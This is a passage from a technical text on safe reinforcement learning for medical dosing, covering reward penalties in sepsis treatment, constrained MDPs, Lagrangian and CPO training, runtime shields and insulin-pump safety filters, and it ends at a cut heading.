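Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and earlier research to define four kinds of unsafe decision, each an extreme underdose or overdose. They then counted how often doctors had made each one when the patient's condition made it possible.

| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
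| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and a fluid surplus of over 10 litres | Maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

The team kept the original rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, deducted 30 points for each unsafe decision and trained the agent again. At 984,269 points in the records, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original agent recommended 20,079 and the retrained agent 18,929. The retrained agent's total was 12 per cent lower than the doctors', but only 6 per cent lower than the original agent's.

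An agent may accept the penalty for an unsafe decision if it expects the decision to earn more reward than the penalty removes. With these rewards, one percentage point of survival is worth 2 points, so a 30-point penalty offsets a gain of 15 percentage points if we ignore discounting. The agent will still make an unsafe decision that it expects to raise a patient's chance of survival by 16 percentage points. That expectation may be wrong, since records can make withholding a useful drug look helpful. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not appear only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can violate them in exchange for reward elsewhere.

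The team arrived at 30 points by trial and error, looking for a penalty large enough to change the policy. Nobody had decided that avoiding an unsafe decision was worth 15 percentage points of survival. The total penalty also depends on how often the agent acts. Leaving very low blood pressure untreated for four hours incurs 30 points with four-hour steps, but would incur 120 with one-hour steps.

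Some of the remaining unsafe decisions may also arise from grouping different patients together. If the retrained agent kept the original agent's 750 patient states, each state would include people with somewhat different blood pressures, and the agent would have to choose one treatment for all of them.

The retrained agent's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original. Festor and colleagues expected a drop because the new score includes the penalties. If the drop comes entirely from penalties, the agent makes about one unsafe decision for every three patients, and if it comes entirely from deaths, about five more patients in every 100 die. We can't tell which from the scores. They are also hard to believe, because doctors scored 0 on the same scale, which would mean that half their patients died. The original study's score for doctors implied about 22 deaths in 100.

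A penalty above 200 points would outweigh any possible gain in survival, so it would effectively ban a decision that the agent fully controls. Such a large penalty doesn't work for harms that depend partly on chance. Almost any useful dose of insulin carries some risk of low glucose, so an overwhelming penalty for low glucose would lead a pump controller to give hardly any insulin.

The useful range of penalties can be narrow. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017, *Constrained Policy Optimization*) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but spent a lot of time outside the safe area. With a weight of 5, it avoided the penalty but never learned to earn any reward.

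Penalties are a form of reward shaping, which means adding terms to a reward to guide learning. Another form adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ at each step, where $\Phi$ scores how promising a state is, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel out except for the score of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This can help an agent learn from a reward that arrives late, such as survival after 90 days, but it can't make a safe policy beat a dangerous one that already has a higher return. A safety penalty has to change which policy is best, and whether it does depends on its size.

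### A separate limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives the agent a cost at each step as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for an episode of severe low glucose and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected cost within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t\right] \le d.$$

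Here $J_R$ is the expected return and $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$. Designers can include several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose a pump can give one of two doses with a meal. The aggressive dose has a reward of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of causing severe low glucose. The cautious dose has a reward of 6 and no chance of causing it. The constraint limits the overall chance of severe low glucose to 5 per cent. If the pump gives the aggressive dose in a share $p$ of cases, the expected reward is $6 + 4p$ and the chance of severe low glucose is $0.2p$. The best policy within the limit therefore gives the aggressive dose in a quarter of cases ($p = 0.25$), with an expected reward of 7.

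No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the aggressive dose is worth $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the cautious dose 6. The agent therefore always gives the aggressive dose when $\lambda$ is below 20 and always gives the cautious one when it is above 20. At exactly 20, the two doses and all mixtures of them tie, so the agent has no reason to give the aggressive dose 25 per cent of the time rather than every time.

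Patients might reasonably object to a pump that takes a larger risk with them at random. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) acknowledges that it is hard to persuade people to accept random policies because they raise questions of accountability and explanation. In this example, a pump that is not allowed to randomise has to give the cautious dose every time, which lowers the expected reward from 7 to 6. In larger problems, even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

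### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method is a widely used way to train an agent under such a limit. It still penalises cost, but the training algorithm adjusts the penalty $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". Training repeats these steps:

1. Improve the policy, using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
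2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the multiplier changes. In the two-dose example, suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta = 10$, and the agent always switches fully to the better dose. At first it gives the aggressive dose, which puts the cost 0.15 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 1.5 per round. After 14 rounds $\lambda$ reaches 21, and the agent changes to the cautious dose. The cost is now 0.05 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 per round. When it drops below 20, the agent goes back to the aggressive dose and $\lambda$ rises to 21 again.

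This cycle lasts four rounds, and the agent gives the aggressive dose in one of them. The average risk over the cycle meets the limit exactly, but none of the individual policies is the right one. An engineer who stopped training in the round with the aggressive dose would install a pump with four times the permitted risk.

Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should change much faster than the policy, so that the policy can settle. He found that nearly all papers using two speeds did the opposite, which he says "just cannot work". In his small simulation, only the slower of the two settled. He admitted he had not seen a complete analysis of his own version.

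Neural networks' training can oscillate too, although they don't switch all at once as this pump does. When Achiam and colleagues used the Lagrangian method on their four-legged robot, the cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same trade-off, with violations if the multiplier is too small and slow learning if it starts too large. Because violations occur during training, this method can be used to train on simulated patients but not on real ones.

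*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats the oscillation as a control problem. The usual update responds only to accumulated error. The paper adds the other two terms of a PID controller, which respond to the present error and its rate of change. It reports smoother training and the best results at the time on a standard set of safety tasks. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from the ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning.

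Oscillation is still a research problem in 2026. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that unstable multipliers often make existing methods return to policies with high reward and high risk. Its method adds a quadratic penalty that favours safer actions, and it met the limits on every task tested. An alternative that confines the agent to states it estimates to be safe was often too cautious and earned little reward.

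*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to a jump in the penalty multiplier. For a fixed policy, the exact best response is to set the multiplier to zero when the cost is below the limit and to its largest allowed value when the cost is above it. The paper's method replaces this jump with a smooth response that can start before the average cost reaches the limit. In HASARD, a set of simulated tasks where the agent acts on camera images, the agent trained this way earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limits. The proof that training converges covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks, and even then the final policy may exceed the limit by a bounded amount.

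Despite these problems, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are usually the wrong choice for non-negotiable requirements. One of their tests required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalties across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 did. The Lagrangian method reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt means training the model again.

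They still recommend penalties for preferences. A designer who would like a pump to change its dose less often could reasonably penalise changes, because extra changes are acceptable if they improve glucose control enough.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training, not just the last one. Each round works as follows:

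1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the expected cost.
3. Among the policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit.
4. Check this choice against the recorded data, and take a smaller step if it breaks the limit.

If no nearby policy meets the limit, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces the cost. Unlike the Lagrangian method, CPO recalculates its multiplier in each round, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the policy. In the dosing example, an agent that first gave the aggressive dose 5 per cent of the time would increase that share in small steps and stop at 25 per cent.

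The small steps matter because the estimates come from the old policy's experience and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. If $\delta$ is the largest permitted difference between the two policies, the exact version of the update guarantees that

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected future cost in the worst state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the limit is 0.05, the guarantee is almost useless unless $\epsilon$ is tiny. The practical algorithm also only approximates the exact update, so its safety has to be shown by testing.

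In the original tests, CPO kept the cost close to the limit on every task. Later comparisons were less favourable. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe RL methods, Lagrangian methods were generally the safest. CPO and its relatives earned high rewards but were less safe when the robots were complex. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL*, CPO's average cost was 16.75, not much below the 19.88 of an agent with no constraint.

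### Average harm and rare catastrophes

The standard CMDP limits an average, so a policy can meet the limit and still occasionally cause severe harm. Let $C$ be the number of hours that a patient's glucose is below 70 mg/dL in a ten-hour night, and consider three invented policies. The first causes half an hour of low glucose every night. The second causes ten hours of it on one night in 20 and none on the others, and the third does the same on one night in 200. The table shows which of four limits each policy meets.

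| Limit | Half an hour every night | Ten hours, 1 night in 20 | Ten hours, 1 night in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.5$ | 0.5, passes | 0.5, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Probability of harm: $\Pr(C > 1) \le 1\%$ | 0%, passes | 5%, fails | 0.5%, passes |
| Worst tail: average of the worst 1% of nights $\le 2$ | 0.5, passes | 10, fails | 5, fails |
| Every step: never below 70 mg/dL | Fails | Fails | Fails |

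Ten hours of low glucose could kill a sleeping patient, yet the limit on the average accepts all three policies. Judged by the average, the policy with one terrible night in 200 looks ten times safer than the one with a brief low every night. The limit on probability also accepts the policy with the rare terrible night, because it counts one hour and ten minutes the same as ten hours. The limit on the worst tail, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), accounts for how bad the worst nights are. Zhao likewise notes that, in clinical use, a limit on expected cost may not be enough if a rare violation is severe.

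Discounting can also understate harm. A CMDP usually discounts costs in the same way as rewards, so low blood glucose that begins hours after a dose may add very little to the total cost.

The driving task in *Saute RL* shows that an average can hide rare runs with high costs. An agent trained with a CVaR limit had an average cost of 1.02 and no cost in at least 90 per cent of runs, but its 99th percentile was 39. The *Saute RL* agent had an average of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of 0. All of its cost therefore came from at most 1 per cent of runs, which must have averaged at least 22 each. The method aims to keep the total cost of every run within a budget, so this result fell slightly short of the goal.

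*Saute RL* includes the remaining budget in the agent's state, so that the agent can act more carefully as the budget runs out. Mguni, Yang and colleagues do the same in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, and also remove any action that would exceed the budget. This guarantees a limit on something the controller fully determines, such as the number of doses in a day, but not that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL, which also depends on future meals and exercise. For such limits they add a check that simulates the next few steps and rejects actions that lead to danger. With that check, their agent kept simulated patients with type 1 diabetes in range 90.9 per cent of the time and never below it, while the best competing method, which had the same check, kept them in range about 69 per cent of the time.

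Another way to apply a limit at each step is to learn a separate multiplier for each state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) does this for a driving planner. The ideal multiplier is zero in a safe state, finite at the edge of safety and infinite where no action can satisfy the limit. In practice, the system treats any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. The vehicle should have avoided a state with an infinite multiplier earlier, just as an insulin pump should have avoided delivering too much insulin, because it can't take the insulin back.

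### Whether a single reward could do the same

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. This suggests that a constraint is only a complicated way of writing a reward, in which case designers could keep using ordinary RL and just choose the reward more carefully.

Szepesvári thinks the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints. Every ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the best policy for the pump above does, giving the aggressive dose a quarter of the time. Any single reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes both of its doses optimal, so always giving the aggressive dose would be optimal too. He uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier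 solves the problem. He still sees a use for ordinary RL algorithms, which can improve the policy while another process keeps adjusting the multiplier.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They show that no single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with a constraint, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the constraint or none does. The full ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

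In the two-dose example, the policy improves as the share $p$ of aggressive doses rises from 0 to 0.25, because it earns more reward and stays within the limit. Beyond 0.25 it gets worse, because it exceeds the limit by more and more. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, since its expected return is a straight line in $p$, which can't rise and then fall.

Skalse and Abate also show that a designer generally can't make an agent risk-averse by changing the reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, any new reward that ranks all possible courses of events in the same order as the old one must give the same returns, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. This rules out economists' standard formulas for risk aversion, in which each further gain counts for less.

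Defenders of the reward hypothesis have some replies. Skalse and Abate prove that for any single policy that doesn't randomise or depend on time, some reward makes it optimal. But a designer would need to know the right policy to write that reward, and would then hardly need RL. Their result about constraints also assumes that the reward uses the original states. Mguni and colleagues turn a problem with a hard budget into an ordinary MDP by including the remaining budget in the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out exactly what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright.

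A device designer can make a hard budget part of an ordinary RL problem if the agent can observe how much of the budget is left. A limit on average cost generally can't be turned into a fixed term in the reward, so the designer needs a method that handles the limit separately or keeps adjusting the penalty.

### Who writes the constraints

A constraint covers only the harm that somebody has thought to include. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained RL "simply shifts the difficulty of designing a reward function" to choosing constraints and weights. The heparin pump example supports their objection. If its designers limited the share of blood tests out of range, pulsed dosing would still meet the limit perfectly, because the limit is measured with the same scheduled tests as the reward. A limit on sudden changes in the infusion rate could prevent the pulses, but the designers would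 first have to anticipate them.

A few severe harms are easier to list than everything of value. In the University of York's account, the sepsis team did not know the ideal dose for a given patient, but its doctors could name options that would be "unquestionably dangerous", such as more fluid for a patient who already has far too much. Designers can use a constraint to exclude such options without having to compare all the acceptable treatments with one another, as they would to define a reward.

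Even a short list of rules can be less clear-cut than it seems. Doctors gave neither a vasopressor nor much fluid in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that this was more common in patients who were less ill overall, so doctors may have tolerated the low pressure on purpose. Some other patients were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment. Conversely, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. There is also no agreed threshold for blood pressure that is too low or too high. A strict ban based on these rules would therefore be wrong for some patients, and the list still omits other hazards, such as giving fluids rapidly to people with heart failure.

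Even an incomplete list of limits has an advantage over penalties, because people can check whether the agent stays within the limits. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a penalty relaxes a safety requirement but can look like routine tuning. But if a manufacturer changes the permitted risk of severe low glucose from 1 to 2 per cent, a hospital or regulator can see the change and object.

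Whoever sets that limit should expect the agent to use all the risk it allows. In the dosing example, the agent takes the full 5 per cent risk because it gets no extra reward for taking less. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, training drove the cost almost exactly to the limit. A hospital that would be alarmed by a 5 per cent rate of severe low glucose should therefore set the limit well below 5 per cent.

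## Runtime shields that block dangerous actions

A limit on expected cost shapes a policy during training, but nothing enforces it once the policy is running in a pump. A shield is a separate component that checks each proposed action at run time and blocks, discourages or replaces those it classifies as dangerous. Engineers who add a shield treat the learned policy as untrusted and don't need to understand it. They do need to know which actions are dangerous in the patient's current state, which requires some knowledge of how the patient will respond.

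### Pumps that suspend insulin

Many people with type 1 diabetes already wear a simple shield, an insulin pump with low-glucose suspension, which stops delivery when the sensor reading falls to a set level. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes an early commercial version, Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, which sounds an alarm and, if the patient doesn't respond, stops insulin for up to two hours. The patient may be unconscious by then, and low glucose that lasts two to four hours can lead to seizures.

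This rule makes low glucose less severe but can't prevent it, because the pump acts only once the reading is low. Newer pumps act on a forecast. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 640G has a low limit that the user sets. The pump suspends insulin when the reading is less than 70 mg/dL above that limit and is predicted to come within 20 mg/dL of it in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump suspends insulin when the reading is below 130 and is predicted to reach 80 or lower in that time.

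No RL dosing policy has clinical evidence comparable to that for suspension. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, with 1,130 participants in total. Ten of the studies were randomised trials. In trials of Medtronic's original rule, reviewed in *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, suspension reduced low glucose but slightly increased high glucose.

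The original rule needs very little information about the patient. It relies on the sensor and on the finding that a short pause in insulin has so far caused only mildly high glucose. But a pause can't undo a dose already delivered, so a shield for an RL policy has to block a dangerous dose before the pump delivers it.

### Planning ahead with a safety game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a set of safety rules and a rough model of everything the environment might do. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen.

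Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. An RL agent learns to operate the valve with as little energy as possible, and the shield looks after the water level. The computation has four steps:

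1. Turn the rules and the model into a game, in which the controller sets the valve and the environment chooses any flow that the model allows.
2. Mark every state that breaks a rule as lost.
3. Mark every state from which the environment can force a loss, whatever the controller does, and repeat until there are no more to mark.
4. At run time, allow only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state.

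The tank's game has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because opening it commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. That can add up to 6 litres, which could take the tank from 94 litres to 100, and checking only one second ahead would not have caught this.

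The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. Replacement also works with a policy that is already trained. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded agent was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never hit a wall and learned faster.

The guarantee holds only if the model covers everything that can really happen. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach. An invented example shows how hard this is for insulin. Suppose a shield assumes that each unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL and that exercise may lower it by another 20. For a patient at 190 with one unit still active, a new dose $u$ must satisfy

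$$190 - 50(u + 1) - 20 \ge 70,$$

so the shield allows up to 1 unit. If another patient's glucose falls by 80 mg/dL per unit, the same dose could take them down to 10 mg/dL, which could kill them. Designers could assume 80 for everyone, but the shield would then allow only 0.25 units, and less sensitive patients would stay high for longer. One way to be less strict is to limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out, which is the aim of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

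### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the learned policy with a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module switches between them. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the module lets an action through only if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. The states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe are called its recoverable region.

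For a small rover, the simple controller can just brake. A rover moving at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ stops within a distance of $v^2/2a$. Phan and colleagues simulate a rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop from top speed. They also require 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors. At top speed, the rover is therefore recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away.

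For an insulin pump, the simple controller switches the insulin off. A patient is in the recoverable region if glucose would then stay above 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL), and the module checks this by simulating the patient. Someone at 150 mg/dL with a lot of active insulin may already be outside the region, even though the reading looks fine.

In the original design, the simple controller keeps control until a person re-enables the other controller. That would be dangerous with insulin, which people with type 1 diabetes can't go without for long. The version by Phan and colleagues hands control back to the policy when a simulation shows that it won't trigger another switch in the next ten steps. While the simple controller is in charge, the system retrains the policy and penalises the actions it would have blocked.

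Phan and colleagues tried this with a deliberately undertrained insulin policy. On its own, the policy left the recoverable region in all 1,000 simulated test runs, but after retraining it did so in none. However, the method needs a model that predicts how the patient will respond, and they left the case where that model is wrong to future work.

An agent trained with a shield may not learn to avoid dangerous actions unless it is penalised for choosing them. In a test with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous action with a safe one and trained the policy only on the replacement. Without its shield, that policy chose a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs, while a policy penalised for its own dangerous choices made none. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield must stay on after training, because an agent whose unsafe choices are always corrected never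 has to learn to avoid them. If such a shield fails in use, the policy behind it may be very dangerous.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a real pendulum and a real wheeled rover. The neural network ran under Linux, while the simple controller and the safety monitor ran in an isolated part of the same chip, so that a delay or cyberattack on one side would not disable the other. The fallback prevented failures on both machines. For the pendulum, the researchers could calculate the states from which the simple controller would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed or how close it gets to obstacles. Engineers have to design a new monitor for each system. Switching back and forth between controllers can also make a machine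 unstable, a problem that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also addresses.

### Changing an action as little as possible

A control barrier function corrects the policy's action instead of replacing the controller. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states with a function $h$ that is zero or more when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it isn't. The action $u$ must keep the rate of change of $h$ above a floor:

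$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. For a limit of 70 mg/dL, a designer might try $h = G - 70$, where $G$ is glucose, and $\alpha(h) = 0.02h$ per minute. Glucose may then fall by 1 mg/dL per minute at 120, by 0.1 at 75 and not at all at 70. Because the allowed rate of fall shrinks to zero at the limit, glucose never crosses it.

Suppose the system follows $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how it changes by itself and $g$ describes the effect of the action. If the policy proposes the action $k(x)$, the controller applies the closest action that meets the condition:

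$$\min_u\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - k(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

A safe proposal passes unchanged. To do this calculation, the designer has to know both $f$ and $g$.

Insulin makes this difficult in two ways. A dose given now hardly affects how fast glucose is falling now, so $G - 70$ is too simple a choice of $h$. Ames and colleagues describe an extension for actions that work indirectly. A pump also can't give a negative dose, so if glucose is already falling fast, there may be no available action that meets the condition. The designer has to choose a smaller safe set that excludes these states, like the recoverable region in Simplex. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) proposes a provably safe insulin controller for patients whose parameters are uncertain.

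### Policies that were safe for one patient

Patients respond differently to insulin, so a policy that stays within its cost limit for one patient may exceed it for another. The expected cost in a constrained MDP is an average over the transition probabilities seen in training. A patient who is more sensitive to insulin has different transition probabilities, so the same policy can have a much higher expected cost.

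*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured this effect in a diabetes simulator. The simulator has nine groups of ten patients, covering type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. Every five minutes, the agent recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of food. The researchers trained each of eight algorithms that enforce constraints during training, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, on one patient per group. They then tested each policy on the other nine patients in that group for seven simulated days.

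| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven algorithms kept the training patient in range more than 80 per cent of the time. On new patients, all seven fell below 80 per cent and a separate index of clinical risk rose. PCPO's small gain means little, because it had already failed on the training patient.

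Kwon and colleagues used a single training patient to represent a shortage of data, so a policy trained on hundreds of patients might lose less. In a much smaller test, Liu and colleagues trained their insulin controller on two simulated adults and tried it on a third. The controller kept that adult's blood glucose in range for 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent in their main experiment. But the test covered only one new patient, and the controller already had a safety filter.

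### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon and colleagues left the policies as they were and added a predictive shield. Its forecasting model learns a set of typical glucose responses, then finds the mixture that best fits a patient's recent records. It can therefore adapt to a new patient without retraining. At each decision, the shield works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalises every dose of insulin.
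2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecast.
3. If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the doses that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every available amount of food. It then forecasts glucose for each pair.
4. It penalises a pair if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which lies somewhat below 180.
5. The policy chooses an action using the adjusted probabilities.

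Another rule penalises every dose setting except the two lowest while glucose is between 70 and 180, regardless of the forecast. Some of the shield's benefit may come from this simple cap.

In type 1 diabetes, the shield raised time in range by an average of about 6 percentage points for six of the algorithms. CUP and PCPO did very slightly worse with it, so the average across all eight was 4.5 points. The gains were larger for type 2 patients with a pump, ranging from 2 points for PCPO to 14 for PPO-Lag, which rose from 79 to 93 per cent. For type 2 patients without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, but glucose became more variable under three of the algorithms.

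The researchers also tested a shield with fixed rules. When glucose is below 70, it blocks insulin and forces the patient to eat. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. When glucose is above 250, it forces an insulin dose unless at least 2 units are still active. The table shows the results in type 1 diabetes for two of the algorithms. A higher risk index is worse.

| Policy and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
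|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The fixed rules often made control worse overall. Kwon and colleagues explain that a forced dose could push glucose too low. The shield would then make the patient eat, and glucose would rise again. Even so, the fixed rules resulted in the fewest low-glucose events. A doctor worried mainly about severe lows at night might prefer them to the predictive shield, despite their worse risk index.

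These results don't count against the suspension feature in real pumps, which only stops insulin and never forces a dose or a snack. In trials, it increased high glucose only slightly.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about their shield. Let $\widehat{BG}_\tau$ be the forecast glucose at time $\tau$ and $BG_\tau$ the real value. The theorem assumes that, for any action, the forecast is unlikely to be too high by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ at any time in the forecast period:

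$$\Pr\Bigl(\max_\tau \bigl(\widehat{BG}_\tau - BG_\tau\bigr) \le \varepsilon\Bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$. If the shield permits an action only when its forecast stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$, real glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 10$, if the forecast never drops below 80 and is never more than 10 too high, real glucose never drops below 70.

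The assumption is doubtful for some patients. The researchers chose the margin of 10 mg/dL because it is about twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in the main forecasting test. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. These averages include forecasts that were too low, which don't matter for the theorem. Still, the average error for children with type 1 is three times the margin, so the shield will probably often pass a dose that leads to low glucose in these patients.

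Even a small $\alpha$ would not be very reassuring, because it applies to each decision. With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, the theorem would allow an average of almost three failures in a day of 288 decisions. The probability also refers to an action fixed in advance. The shield compares many forecasts and passes the actions with favourable ones, which are more likely to be too high, so the failure rate among those actions can exceed $\alpha$.

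The theorem covers only actions that the shield permits, but the policy can still take the others. The shield multiplies the probability of each flagged action by a small number and then rescales the probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{M(s,a)},$$

where $M$ is −5, −10 or −15 for a flagged action and 0 for an action that gets no penalty. Suppose $M = -5$ and the policy gives a flagged dose a probability of 90 per cent. The shield reduces this to about 6 per cent. If the policy started at 99.9 per cent, the dose would keep a probability of 87 per cent. At −15, both would fall below 0.1 per cent. A weak penalty therefore does least when the policy strongly prefers a dangerous dose. If the shield flags every dose it checks, it also pushes the policy towards doses that it hasn't checked.

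The pause between 60 and 80 mg/dL leaves another gap. Kwon and colleagues added it because small errors near the threshold made the shield recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. But a patient at 75 mg/dL has little room for a mistake, and only the cap on larger doses protects them from the policy. Below 70, the simulator rejects insulin doses with or without a shield. A real pump without that rule would need another safeguard for readings between 60 and 70.

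### When the forecast is wrong

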